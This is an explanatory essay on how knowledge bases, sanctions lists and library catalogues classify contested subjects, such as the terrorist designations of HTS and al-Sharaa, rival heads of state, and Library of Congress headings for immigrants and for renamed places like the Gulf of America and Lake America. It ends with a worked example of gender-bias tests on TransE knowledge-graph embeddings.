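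Classifying a group as a "terrorist organisation" is harder than classifying a tower as a skyscraper, because the class condemns the group as well as describing its methods. "Government" can mean whoever runs the ministries or whoever has the right to run them, and "head of state" is ambiguous in the same way. Two editors can therefore agree on everything a group has done and still disagree about its class. DanNet, a Danish lexical database, records the condemnation in "terrorist organisation" as a sentiment score of −3. Its example sentence for the concept is about Nelson Mandela's African National Congress, which many governments regarded as a terrorist organisation.

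### Criteria in ontologies and event databases

In 2018 Wikidata's item *terrorist (Q14886050)* described a terrorist as a person who pursues an aim "with terrorist tactics". This definition is circular, so an editor deciding whether to call someone a terrorist could only look for a source that used the word.

Keet contrasts two published ontologies. One, from 2020, has classes for terrorists and terrorist groups. The other, a 2012 ontology of cyberterrorism, has a general class of actors, with subclasses for various kinds of insiders and protestors. Keet also points out that the categories for targets matter. If the only suitable one is "government building", an attack on a state hospital and an attack on a military base look the same in the data. Users then cannot tell whether a group attacks patients or soldiers, which they often need to know before calling it terrorist.

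The Financial Industry Business Ontology, a vocabulary for banks, has a class for organisations that exist to commit illegal acts. According to Open Risk Manual's *Illegal Organization*, the definition rests on law "and not morality". That works for money laundering, a crime almost everywhere. But an armed rebellion is illegal under the laws of the state it fights, and if the rebels win, they make the laws. The class would therefore need to specify whose law applies and when.

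The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile, classifies attacks rather than groups. An attack must be intentional, involve violence or the threat of it, and come from a non-state actor. It must also meet at least two of three criteria: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal; it is meant to intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims; it falls outside legitimate warfare. People with opposite sympathies could agree on most of these criteria but may well disagree about which warfare is legitimate. Leaving out states is also a value judgment. Under these rules, a bombing by HTS fighters in November 2024 could count as terrorism, but not the same bombing by the same men a few months later, when they were soldiers of the Syrian state.

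### How al-Sharaa came on and off the lists

The US listed al-Sharaa's earlier group, al-Nusra Front, in 2012, according to L'Orient Today's *US revokes foreign terrorist designation for Syria's HTS* (2025). The UN Security Council listed it in May 2013 as another name for al-Qaida in Iraq and gave it a separate entry a year later. On 24 July 2013 the Council added al-Sharaa under his nom de guerre, Abu Mohammed al-Jawlani. In May 2018 the US added HTS to its existing designation of al-Nusra, according to CSIS's *Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS)*.

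The offensive against Assad began on 27 November 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). The rebels captured Damascus on 8 December, as Oreg recounts in *Ahmed al-Sharaa, Syria's New Leader*, and al-Sharaa became interim president on 29 January 2025 while still on the UN list. According to the entry published by the United Nations, on 16 October 2025 the UN replaced "al-Jawlani" with his real name and added a Syrian passport issued three days after he took office.

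Three weeks later, on 6 November, the Council removed him and his interior minister from the list by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. The United Nations' official summary, *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2799 (2025), Removing Syria's Transitional President, Interior Minister* (2025), quotes the American delegate calling the vote a "clear political signal" and reports that France and Russia stressed Syria's economic recovery. China objected that many foreign fighters remained in the country. The Council was deciding whether sanctions should continue, and none of these arguments was about whether al-Sharaa had led a group linked to al-Qaida. Members could have agreed on every fact about his past and still voted differently.

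### A bare type and a dated statement

Suppose one editor entered al-Sharaa as a terrorist in 2014, and another recorded the UN listing with its dates.

| | Bare type | Dated, attributed statement |
|---|---|---|
| What the entry contains | terrorist | under UN sanctions for links to al-Qaida, 24 July 2013 to 6 November 2025 |
| Answer for January 2020 | terrorist | listed by the UN |
| Answer for December 2026 | terrorist | no longer listed by the UN |

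If the first editor deleted the type now, the answer for 2020 would disappear too. The second editor's statement stays true whatever the Council does next, but a truthy query would still make the listing look current. Under Wikidata's ranking rules, an editor could prevent this by adding a "no value" statement with preferred rank once the last listing ends.

The exact wording of the attribution also matters. The UN list covers people and groups associated with al-Qaida or Islamic State, so "designated a terrorist by the UN" is already a paraphrase.

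Published databases often separate a group's type from its disputed designation but omit who made the designation and when. In September 2025, GPTKB classified HTS neutrally as an "organization" and had a separate field for its designation, but that field read "terrorist organization (by several countries)", without naming the countries or giving dates. The same entry listed the Syrian government among the group's opponents, although al-Sharaa was by then running that government. The Counter Extremism Project's *Al-Nusra Front (Hayat Tahrir al-Sham)* still described al-Nusra in July 2026 as a group that "seeks to replace the Assad regime", nineteen months after the regime fell.

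OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists with lists of politicians, keeps much better track of its sources. In April 2025 its entry for *Abu Mohammed Al-Jawlani* had the heading "Terrorism · Politician · Sanctioned entity". The heading does not show who applied each label, but the raw data do. By February 2026 his only terrorism tag came from Israel's list. The sanctions tags came from Belgium, the EU and Argentina, while a UN protocol list gave his title as "His Excellency". Two months later the Belgian and EU tags were gone, but the Israeli and Argentine tags remained. The Argentine entry still contained the UN's old description of him, five months after the UN had removed him from its list.

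### One group on four lists

HTS itself stayed on some lists much longer than on others. The United States alone had two designations for it, Foreign Terrorist Organization and Specially Designated Global Terrorist. According to Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps internet companies deal with terrorist content, the first makes supporting the group a crime and subjects its members to immigration restrictions. The second freezes property and can also apply to individual supporters.

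The US revoked the first designation on 8 July 2025. Rubio (2025), in *Revoking The Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation Of Hay'at Tahrir Al-Sham*, cited the group's announced dissolution and the new government's commitment to fight terrorism. A State Department spokesperson told Rudaw that HTS still remained under the second designation as an alias of al-Nusra. The UN Security Council (2026) removed the group on 27 February 2026, and the European Commission (2026) followed on 9 March. The US lifted its last designation on 24 August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from state sponsors of terrorism list*.

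| Was HTS on the list? | US, Foreign Terrorist Organization | US, Global Terrorist | UN | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 January 2026 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 April 2026 | no | yes | no | no |
| 1 September 2026 | no | no | no | no |

A knowledge base that takes its terrorist groups from a single list adopts the policy of whoever wrote that list. On New Year's Day 2026, it would have classed HTS as terrorist if it used the UN list, but not if it used the list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations. The Council had by then removed al-Sharaa from the UN list, but software that combined that list with a rule that the leader of a terrorist organisation is a terrorist would have restored the label.

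A list's scope is also a policy choice. Tech Against Terrorism's *Who Designates Terrorism?* (2023) notes that the UN list covers only associates of Islamic State and al-Qaida, and that the UN encourages states to keep their own lists for other groups. Hamas is therefore not on the UN list, although the United States, the EU, Britain and Israel all designate it as a terrorist group. A programmer who treats every group missing from the UN list as non-terrorist adds a judgment to the knowledge base that the UN never made.

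Combining official lists helps less than their number implies, because the 23 that named al-Sharaa in April 2025 reflected far fewer than 23 independent judgments. Thirteen gave the same height of 1.70 metres, and several had almost the same text. Many governments adopt UN decisions. Britain removed al-Nusra three days after the Council did, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) gives the UN's decision as the reason. *Threat Perception, Policy Diffusion, and the Logic of Terrorist Group Designation* (El Masri and Phillips, 2021) finds that the US list has the most influence on other countries' lists.

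Editors also have to decide whether HTS and al-Nusra are the same group. In July 2016 al-Sharaa announced that al-Nusra had changed its name and had no outside affiliation, but the UN kept the old entry and treated the later names as aliases. GPTKB lists al-Nusra as a predecessor of HTS, while the Counter Extremism Project describes it as part of the HTS coalition. By choosing how to link the two names, an editor can settle whether HTS counts as a terrorist group without ever using the word "terrorist". If HTS is an alias, every designation of al-Nusra applies to it. If al-Nusra is a predecessor, someone has to decide whether to designate HTS as well. If al-Nusra is only one member of a coalition, its designation may not cover the other members.

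Some strange types are plain mistakes. One OpenSanctions record that lists al-Nusra as an alias has the type "Company" and the status "Active", probably because the database matched it to an entry in a business register.

### Two presidents of one country

Heads of state raise the same problem, because a database can record either who exercises power or who has a right to the office. In its April 2025 version, OpenSanctions listed al-Sharaa's position from December 2024 as "de facto (2024-2025)". By February 2026 this had become "head of state (2024-2025)", which removed the hint that his authority had been in doubt. EveryPolitician, a database of office-holders that draws mainly on Wikidata, lists his presidency three times, once from 29 January 2025 and twice without dates.

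Many databases allow only one current holder of an office, a rule that fails when two people claim the same post. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, declared himself acting president. The United States and dozens of other governments recognised him, while Nicolás Maduro, president since 2013, kept control of the army and the ministries.

If a database allows only one holder of an office at a time, an editor who enters Guaidó as president must give Maduro's term an end date. The database then records that Maduro's presidency ended in January 2019, which his supporters deny. An editor who keeps Maduro must leave Guaidó out or invent a separate office for him. If software treats the person with the latest start date as the current president, it returns Guaidó, although nobody intended that rule to settle who governs Venezuela.

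Wikidata's editors can list both men, but if the two entries have equal rank, a truthy query would return both names without showing that they are rivals. The same happens with the two countries listed for the port of Tarn.

Afghanistan shows the limits of creating separate offices. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they replaced the Islamic Republic with an Islamic Emirate, while a diplomat from the fallen republic kept the country's seat at the UN. An editor could create one office for the republic's president and another for the emirate's leader, so that neither had two holders. But somebody would still have to decide which office counts when a user asks for Afghanistan's head of state. As with disputed territory, separate fields for control and recognition would allow the database to provide an answer without an editor deciding who has the right to rule.

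### A fixed definition or attribution only

The main advantage of a fixed definition is that it makes groups comparable. If coders apply the same checklist to every attack, researchers can compare countries and decades, whatever each government called the attackers. They can also examine how governments decide which groups to list as terrorist. El Masri and Phillips find that the severity of a group's attacks is not the main reason governments list it, and that Islamist groups are more likely to be listed than others. Discovering this requires a measure of violence that is independent of the lists.

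Some people also defend using the word "terrorist" on moral grounds, arguing that a neutral word such as "militant" conceals what a group does to civilians. After the BBC declined to call Hamas terrorists in its own voice, the British defence secretary, Grant Shapps, said its policy was "verging on the disgraceful".

Whoever writes the definition of terrorism decides some of the disputes in advance. A definition limited to non-state actors can never apply to a state's army, however many civilians it kills. Coders also have to infer motives that attackers may not have stated.

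The alternative is to record only who has called a group terrorist. *Freedom fighter or terrorist?* (ewishart) describes this as the practice of the BBC and, with similar rules, of the news agency AFP. Their journalists report that governments have designated Hamas a terrorist group, but leave the judgment to the audience. This approach helps a knowledge base because editors with opposite views of HTS can still agree on when the UN listed it, and can check the document if they are unsure. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, describes a related proposal to ask contributors for evidence and keep track of their backgrounds.

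Statements that are each neutral can add up to a biased collection. If governments are more likely to list Islamist groups than others, a database of designations will reproduce that bias even if every entry is accurate. Groups that no government has listed will have no label. Editors also choose which governments' lists to include, and a database that attributes every designation to the United States or the European Union still leaves out other governments' judgments.

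Attribution is also inconvenient for people who need a yes or no, such as internet platform staff deciding whether to delete a video. Tech Against Terrorism argues that governments should make this judgment rather than leave it to companies, and finds that platforms are more likely to remove a group's material once a government has designated the group. GIFCT's *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists*, guidance for technology companies, says that the lists give them legal grounds to act. Yet Tech Against Terrorism also calls the designation processes "fragmented and incoherent". In January 2026, for example, two platforms checking different lists from the same government could have reached opposite answers about HTS.

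## Place names and migrants in Library of Congress headings

Librarians also depend on a list that a government institution controls. Cataloguers add subject headings to each book's record so that readers can find every book on a subject, whatever words the titles use. Most English-language libraries take these headings from the Library of Congress, whose first duty is to serve the US Congress. Its list is a controlled vocabulary, meaning that it has one preferred term for each subject. The most public disputes about the list concern people who live in the United States without permission and, since 2025, places that President Trump has renamed.

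### How headings are linked and approved

Each heading has a record with two main kinds of link. "Used for" references lead to the official heading from other names that a reader might try. The record for North America's highest mountain has more than 40 of these, many from Alaska Native languages, but only one name can be the heading. "Broader term" links lead from a narrow subject to a wider one. They are looser than Wikidata's subclass links because the narrower subject can be either a kind of the wider one or a part of it, as the Bay of Campeche is part of the Gulf of Mexico.

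Cataloguers also join topics to places, as in "Submarine valleys--Mexico, Gulf of". Such a combination can be the broader term for particular valleys. Librarianship Studies' *Library of Congress Subject Headings* (2017) counts 242,511 topical and 61,885 geographic headings, with almost 300,000 references between headings and about 363,000 references from unused terms. The Library adds about 5,000 headings a year.

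Since about 1993, cataloguers at other libraries have been able to propose headings too. *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. The cataloguer must show "literary warrant", meaning that a book they are cataloguing needs the heading. They can also cite reference works and the words that people familiar with the subject use. The Library puts the proposal on a monthly "tentative list" and invites comments. Its staff then approve the proposal, return it for revision or reject it. Most proposals are routine. If "Boating with dogs" exists, a cataloguer can propose "Boating with cats" on the same pattern.

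In 2008 the Library of Congress rejected the proposed heading "Water scarcity" because the existing heading "Water-supply" was neutral and did not require a judgment about how much water there was. As a result, cataloguers cannot mark a book as being about shortages. The Library's reason is weak, since the heading would only have recorded that a book discusses scarcity, not that water is scarce.

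The Library can also change what a heading implies by moving it. The cataloguers who proposed "Blackface" wanted it under "Racism in popular culture", but the Library put it under "Impersonation". A reader who starts from racism and follows the links down will not reach it. Bailund and colleagues argue that the Library has used neutrality to exclude or soften headings about prejudice. They studied rejections from 2005 to 2024, so their findings don't show how often the Library accepted similar headings. They acknowledge many successes, such as the change from "Slaves" to "Enslaved persons" in 2023.

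### Why other libraries inherit the headings

Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing documents, reports that virtually every academic and research library in the United States uses the list, as do many national libraries elsewhere. The list is in the public domain, and other vocabularies derive from it, including a French-language one used in Canada. Library and Archives Canada, the national library, aligns its practice with the Library of Congress "as closely as possible".

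Libraries use Library of Congress headings mainly to save money. Few can afford to maintain a vocabulary of their own, according to Everybody's Libraries, a blog by the librarian who runs the Online Books Page. Using the same headings lets them copy records, share the work of cataloguing and search several collections at once. Many import records automatically from shared systems and commercial suppliers, so they adopt new headings without anyone on their staff deciding to.

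Software could strengthen this effect. Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026) reports that Library staff have processed all 20.3 million catalogue records for use with AI and are building tools that suggest subject headings.

### "Illegal aliens", 2014 to 2021

In 2014 students at Dartmouth College petitioned the Library of Congress to stop using the heading "Illegal aliens", a campaign later covered in the documentary *Change the Subject*. The Library refused at first. In March 2016, after the American Library Association had supported the students, it announced that it would replace the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration".

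Republicans in the House of Representatives objected to the change. In a report on the Library's budget, a House committee instructed the Library to keep headings that matched the wording of federal immigration law, and the Library suspended the change. According to Hanging Together, a blog of the library cooperative OCLC, Congress blocked it. Bailund and colleagues describe an attempted intervention, after which the Library backtracked under political pressure. Their wording is more accurate, because the law that Congress passed required only that the Library make its approval process transparent. The committee's instruction was not law, but it put pressure on the Library because Congress controls the Library's budget.

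The Library responded to the new law in 2017 with H 204, a rule that any proposed heading should use "neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology". It has never defined either word. Bailund and colleagues point out that the two can conflict, since "neutral" can mean not taking sides in a dispute, while an unbiased person may still take a side. Defenders of "Illegal aliens" could call the heading neutral because it followed the law, while opponents could call it biased because it described people by an offence.

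In November 2021 the Library announced that it would drop the heading after all. It did not return to its 2016 plan or adopt the term that an American Library Association committee had recommended.

| Proposal or decision | Replacement for "Illegal aliens" |
|---|---|
| Library of Congress, 2016 (suspended) | Noncitizens; Unauthorized immigration |
| American Library Association committee | Undocumented immigrants |
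| Library of Congress, 2021 (adopted) | Noncitizens; Illegal immigration |

The 2021 headings were still in place when Bailund and colleagues published their study in March 2026. The Library now applies the word "illegal" to an activity instead of a person. That answers those who object to calling people illegal, but not the librarians who say that the word wrongly treats all undocumented immigrants as criminals. Part of their complaint can be checked against US law, under which entering the country without permission is a crime, while staying after a visa expires is generally a civil matter. But choosing which word a catalogue should use is still a value judgment.

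The new headings also affect which books a reader can find. The committee's proposal would have renamed the old heading but kept it for the same group of people. The Library's solution has no heading for that group alone, because "Noncitizens" also includes foreign students and permanent residents. A reader who wants books about undocumented people has to combine "Noncitizens" with "Illegal immigration", and may miss a book that a cataloguer filed under only one.

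### The Gulf of Mexico and Denali

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14172, directing the Secretary of the Interior to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and restore Denali's former name, Mount McKinley. The federal government had called the mountain McKinley from 1896 to 2015, according to Juneau Empire's *Five months after Trump order* (2025).

The US Board on Geographic Names, a body of representatives from federal agencies, normally decides such names for the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions* (2026), the Board's usual policies do not generally apply when a president orders a change. In that case, the Board publishes the new name and updates the official databases. The Library of Congress has a representative on the Board's committees for domestic and foreign names.

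The Library's proposals appeared on a tentative list dated 13 February, with comments due by 18 February. Emails in *Deadline today for comments for Library of Congress* (Lantrip 2025) show that subscribers to the Library's announcements heard about the list at 8:30 on the morning of the 18th, which left cataloguers only that day to comment. The WAML Information Bulletin, a publication for map librarians, also reports that the Library had backdated its announcement. The Interior Secretary did not tell the Board to restore the name McKinley until 14 February, a day after the date on the list.

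The Library approved the changes on 14 March, according to Code4Lib's *On Searching for Library Standards that Align with Library Values* (2026).

### How one new name changed 44 records

The list published by the Library of Congress (2025) has 45 entries. One is about Denali, and the other 44 follow from the Gulf's new name. Nineteen of these are headings that contained the old name, including the one for the Gulf itself. Another 22 kept their names but moved under a renamed broader term. Two needed new definitions, and one was a new general heading about the offshore oil industry.

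| Heading before the change | What the Library changed |
|---|---|
| Mexico, Gulf of | now "America, Gulf of" |
| Agassiz Valleys | moved from "Submarine valleys--Mexico, Gulf of" to "Submarine valleys--America, Gulf of" |
| Campeche, Bay of (Mexico) | moved under "America, Gulf of" |
| BP Deepwater Horizon Explosion and Oil Spill, 2010 | moved under "Oil spills--America, Gulf of" |
| World War, 1939-1945--Campaigns--Mexico, Gulf of | now ends in "America, Gulf of" |
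| Texas, South | definition now mentions the Gulf of America |

Five more headings for undersea valleys and canyons changed in the same way as the heading for the Agassiz Valleys, although nobody had disputed their names or locations. They changed because the Library includes the name of a place in its headings for topics there, so changing one name forces changes to other headings. This sometimes creates an anachronism, as in the heading for naval campaigns of the Second World War.

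The Library kept "Gulf of Mexico" and "Mexico, Gulf of" as references to the new heading. If a catalogue's software uses these references, a reader who searches for the old name still finds the books, listed under the new one. The executive order went further, requiring the Interior Secretary to remove the old names from the federal database.

### The Library's reason and the cataloguers' objections

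The Library said it was following the Board on Geographic Names. There is a good case for this rule, because if Library staff judged every disputed name themselves, they would need a position on each, and politicians would have more reason to press them. ISO follows the UN's list of countries for the same reason. The rule also applied when the result pleased the other side. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions* (2025) notes that "Denali" had itself replaced "McKinley" in federal use through an Interior Secretary's order.

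The American Library Association's Subject Analysis Committee opposed the changes in a letter reprinted by Stephen's Lighthouse, a library blog. It based some of its objections on the Library's own rules. A heading should reflect the words books use, but "Gulf of America" was less than a month old. The Library's interim guidelines on Indigenous headings promise consultation with the community described, and Indigenous Alaskans had opposed the name McKinley. The committee also cited the Library's use of "Bight of Biafra" instead of "Bight of Bonny" as a precedent for ignoring political renamings. That example counts against the Library only if the Board had adopted "Bonny", which the committee does not claim in the letter.

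The committee also objected that the two names do not cover the same water. The executive order defined the area to be renamed as the US continental shelf, extending to the sea boundary with Mexico and Cuba. The Bay of Campeche, on Mexico's coast, lies outside that area, yet the Library placed it under "America, Gulf of". The Library copied this wider meaning from the Board's database, which had already extended the name beyond the area in the order. BBC's *Google Maps updates Gulf of Mexico name for US users* quotes the database's entry, which describes the whole gulf, with its southern shores in Mexico.

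Objections from users abroad are the hardest to answer. A US executive order does not bind libraries in Mexico City or Sydney, and their users had only one day to comment. The Board's names are official only for the US federal government. As a federal institution, the Library can reasonably use them for its own collection, but the same headings then appear in thousands of catalogues elsewhere.

The Associated Press, the American news agency, uses a different rule. According to The Canadian Press' *The Associated Press says it will still refer to Lake Ontario* (2026), the agency accepts "Mount McKinley" because the mountain is entirely within the United States and the president has authority over federal place names. It keeps "Gulf of Mexico" because Mexico shares the gulf. A similar rule for headings would address most objections from abroad, but not that of Indigenous Alaskans, who live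 in the United States and had no say in the change.

### Lake Ontario becomes "America, Lake"

On 27 August 2026, after trade talks with Canada broke down, Trump ordered federal agencies to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America". The lake lies on the border between the two countries and had carried its name for more than 400 years. Under a 1989 agreement, the Board normally coordinates with Canada on the names of cross-border features, but a presidential order bypasses that procedure. Within two days, the Interior Department changed the name in the database of domestic names. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA updates Lake Ontario to Lake America in official Geographic Names Server* (2026) announced the same change in the database of foreign names.

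The Library then scheduled the new heading on 3 September, announced on the 4th that there would be no comment period, and approved "America, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)" on the 11th, according to Fox (2026) in *Library of Congress*, a post on a blog for academic librarians.

| | Gulf of Mexico and Denali | Lake Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 20 January 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
| Time for public comments | one day | none |
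| New heading approved | 14 March 2025 | 11 September 2026 |
| Days from order to approval | 53 | 15 |

By comparison, more than seven years passed between the students' petition and the end of "Illegal aliens". The Library was still accepting comments on at least one other list that month, which was open until 21 September (Library of Congress, 2026). In the list for Lake Ontario, the Library cited the 1947 law that established the Board's authority over names in federal departments (Library of Congress, 2026).

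This list had four entries, far fewer than the one for the Gulf. Three gave new names to the lake, its region and its watershed. The fourth moved the Golden Horseshoe, the densely populated area of Canada around Toronto, under "America, Lake, Region". In a second list, the Library of Congress (2026) changed its classification, the system of codes that determines where books stand on the shelves. It renamed the lake in the section on the War of 1812 and gave the Canadian shore the caption "America, Lake, region, Ont."

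Canada's national library then announced a Canadian heading with the old name and told its staff to stop using the American one, in a notice of 25 September reproduced in Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026). It already had a separate list for such cases, which Library and Archives Canada's *Canadian Subject Headings* describes as following most of the Library of Congress's policies and departing from its headings only after an investigation. The notice does not mention the region or the watershed, so it is unclear which broader term a Canadian cataloguer should use for the Golden Horseshoe.

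Before the Library had acted, a committee of cataloguers in Australia already expected the lake's heading to change, according to ALIA's *In the news*. Australian libraries that import American records will receive a name that neither their own government nor Canada's has adopted.

### What Google Maps shows in each country

Google depends on the same federal database but varies the names it shows by the user's country. In February 2025 it announced that users in the United States would see "Gulf of America", those in Mexico would see "Gulf of Mexico", and everyone else would see both, as AFP's *Google changes name of Gulf of Mexico to 'Gulf of America'* (2025) reported. Mexico objected that the United States had no legal right to rename the gulf. Google's *How GNIS' Lake Ontario/Lake America name change in the U.S. will appear* (2026) applied the same policy to the lake, with "Lake America"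 for users in the United States, "Lake Ontario" for those in Canada, and both names for everyone else.

Google's policy partly resembles a resolution by the United Nations' experts on geographical names, which accepts each country's name for a shared feature when the countries cannot agree on one. But Google Maps shows both names only to people in other countries. People in the United States and Mexico see only their own government's name, with no sign of the dispute. Ford and Graham criticised this kind of personalisation in Google's search results.

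Google's approach also depends on knowing where the user is. In September 2026, Canadian public bodies found "Lake America" on their own websites, although Google Maps itself showed "Lake Ontario" in Canada. The Map Room's *Lake Ontario* (2026), a post on a Canadian blog about maps, explains that web developers had embedded Google's maps without setting the region to Canada, so the maps defaulted to the American version. According to Money.ca's *'We will always stand up for our province'*, the sites that needed correcting included those of Ontario's liquor retailer and its transit agency. These organisations displayed a name they hadn't chosen because they had left blank an optional setting that had not visibly affected the lake's name until then.

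Mapmakers outside the government could choose whether to adopt the new name. Apple followed Google in adopting it, and the atlas publisher Rand McNally (2026) put the old name in parentheses under the new one where there was space. MapQuest refused the change. The Map Room opposes the renaming but defends Google's policy of following official databases, because the alternative is to let a company decide which names and borders are right. The same argument supports the Library's rule. Unlike Google, which can show different names to different users, the Library has to put one name at the top of each record.

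### Local substitutes and what they cost

A library can replace a heading it dislikes in its own catalogue. The Online Books Page, a catalogue of free books on the web, is keeping "Lake Ontario". Its librarian explained his reasoning on the blog Everybody's Libraries before the Library of Congress had acted. He judged headings by whether they help readers find books, respect the people concerned, and match other libraries' headings. He thought "Lake America" failed the first two tests because few people use the name and Trump had announced it to retaliate against Canada. The only reason to adopt it was to match other libraries, and he already had software that converts between local and standard headings. He will reconsider if the everyday name changes or a proper consultation takes place.

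Most libraries have no such software, but some can use a tool from OCLC, which runs WorldCat, a catalogue shared by libraries worldwide. OCLC's *Create locally preferred subjects for display and search expansion* describes how a library uploads a table of headings and substitutes. The tool changes only what readers see on that library's site. If a reader clicks on the substitute "Lake Ontario", the system searches for the original heading, "America, Lake", and displays it again, so OCLC lets libraries add a message to warn readers. A second table can add the official heading to a search for the old name.

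The tool accepts up to 2,000 rows. It allows wildcards, so one row can replace a heading wherever it appears with a subtopic, but the wildcard does not work next to a parenthesis. One row could therefore cover "America, Gulf of" and all its subtopics, while "America, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)" needs a separate row for each subtopic. OCLC's example is the lake's heading with the subtopic "Regulation."

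Changing the records themselves is more thorough but can split a collection. Suppose a library in Toronto has 60 books under "Ontario, Lake" and each year imports records for 5 new books under "America, Lake". After two years, a search for the old heading finds 60 books and a search for the new one finds 10. For one search to find all 70, the library must convert one group of records or link the two headings, and must keep doing so as new records arrive.

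Managers at research libraries described further problems with local headings in a discussion summarised by Hanging Together. Most could not spare staff just to maintain headings. Some library systems do not allow local headings, or overwrite them during updates, and the companies that libraries pay to keep headings current do not usually cover local ones. Local headings are also hard to share. The University of Manitoba replaced "Indians of North America" with its own headings for Indigenous peoples, but could not pass them on to databases such as WorldCat. Some managers feared that local fixes would reduce the pressure on the Library to improve the headings that everyone uses.

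Several countries and communities avoid some of these problems by using published vocabularies that many libraries can share. New Zealand has a list of Māori subject headings, and in 2019 Australia's national library began using a thesaurus for material on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. The small library described in the Code4Lib talk considered the Getty's art and architecture thesaurus, the LGBTQ vocabulary Homosaurus, and Wikidata. The first two cover only particular fields, and a library that adopted Wikidata's categories would inherit its disputes over gender, ethnicity and borders.

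A replacement name is easiest to maintain when it covers the same subject as the official one. The Library kept the same record number when it changed the lake's heading, so software that stores the number can show "Lake Ontario" to Canadian readers and "Lake America" to others. The change to "Illegal aliens" is harder to handle because the Library divided that heading in two. A library that prefers "Undocumented immigrants" cannot substitute it for "Noncitizens" everywhere, because that would mislabel books about foreign students and permanent residents. Someone would have to check which books belong under the narrower term.

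## Models trained on knowledge-base data

When a developer trains a model on a knowledge base, the categories become numbers. The numbers for each item form an embedding, which the model learns so that related items lie close together. Readers can see a Library of Congress heading they dislike on the record, but they can't tell from a model's odd prediction which statement or class led to it. Developers use embeddings to guess missing facts, to check new facts before adding them, and as extra input for language models.

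### How TransE predicts an occupation

TransE (2013) is one of the simplest methods for learning embeddings from a knowledge base. It represents every person, relation and value as a list of numbers of the same length. For a true statement, the subject's numbers plus the relation's numbers should be close to the value's numbers.

The model's numbers start out random. During training, a program takes each statement in the knowledge base, swaps in a random subject or value to make versions it treats as false, and adjusts the numbers so that the original statement scores better. Some of the altered versions may be facts that nobody has recorded, and training then treats their absence from the knowledge base as evidence that they are untrue.

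Suppose a knowledge base lists no occupation for a person named Dana, and each embedding has only two numbers. Dana is at (2, 1) and the relation "occupation" is (3, 2), so their sum is (5, 3). "Teacher", at (5, 5), is 2.0 away from the sum, "banker", at (7, 1), is 2.8 away, and "nurse", at (1, 7), is 5.7 away. The model predicts that Dana is a teacher because "teacher" is closest to the sum. Real embeddings often have 100 or 200 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

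### The usual bias test

*Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019), carried out at Amazon, was the first study of such bias. The researchers began by comparing Barack Obama's score for each occupation with Michelle Obama's, but the results were mostly noise. Military commander ranked among the 20 most female occupations, although all 1,077 military commanders in their copy of Wikidata were men.

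Fisher and colleagues then tried a different test, which later studies adopted. They moved a person's embedding a small step towards "male" and away from "female", and checked which occupations became more likely. They repeated this for everyone in the knowledge base and averaged the results.

Suppose "male" is at (8, 3) and "female" at (4, 7). The difference is (4, −4), and adding a quarter of that, (1, −1), moves the sum of Dana and "occupation" from (5, 3) to (6, 2). Fisher and colleagues scored each occupation by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, rather than by measuring distance. A higher score means a more likely occupation. Banker's score before the move is 5 × 7 + 3 × 1 = 38.

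| Occupation | Distance before | Distance after | Score before | Score after | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher (5, 5) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| banker (7, 1) | 2.8 | 1.4 | 38 | 44 | +6 |
| nurse (1, 7) | 5.7 | 7.1 | 26 | 20 | −6 |

The model now predicts that Dana is a banker. By this test, banker counts as a male occupation, nurse as a female one and teacher as neutral.

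The change in banker's score is the step (1, −1) multiplied by banker's numbers, or 1 × 7 − 1 × 1 = 6. Dana's numbers don't affect this change. With TransE and this score, the result is the same for every person, so averaging over millions of people adds no information. The test measures where the model has placed each occupation between "male" and "female", and cannot show whether gender affects some people's predictions more than others'.

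Fisher and colleagues ran the test on Wikidata and on Google's Freebase. These are some of the Wikidata results.

| Occupation | Leans towards | Score | Men in Wikidata | Women in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banker | male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
| engineer | male | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 |
| priest | male | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 |
| nun | female | 0.174 | 8 | 1,754 |
| homekeeper | female | 0.120 | 1 | 322 |
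| nurse | female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |

Nuns are women by definition, so the eight nuns recorded as male are presumably mistakes. But bankers and nurses can be of any gender. Fisher and colleagues let each user decide which occupations a model should treat as gender-neutral.

The scores roughly follow the counts, with exceptions. Men made up a larger share of priests than of bankers, yet banker scored higher, and Fisher and colleagues could not say why. The model also linked "publisher" to the ethnic group "Jewish" more than to "African American", although Wikidata had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. This exception is only apparent, because publishers were about nine times as common among the 1,588 people listed as Jewish as among the 16,280 listed as African American.

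### Thirteen countries and two models

*Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023) examined whether such rankings depend on the data and the model. The team took Wikidata's statements about people from 13 countries and regions, ranging from 3,220 people for Kenya to 426,281 for the United States. They trained two models on the combined 22 million statements, TransE and ComplEx, the second of which multiplies embeddings instead of adding them. Both models learned the facts well. Given a true statement mixed with 50 false ones, TransE ranked the true one among the top ten 84% of the time and ComplEx 98%.

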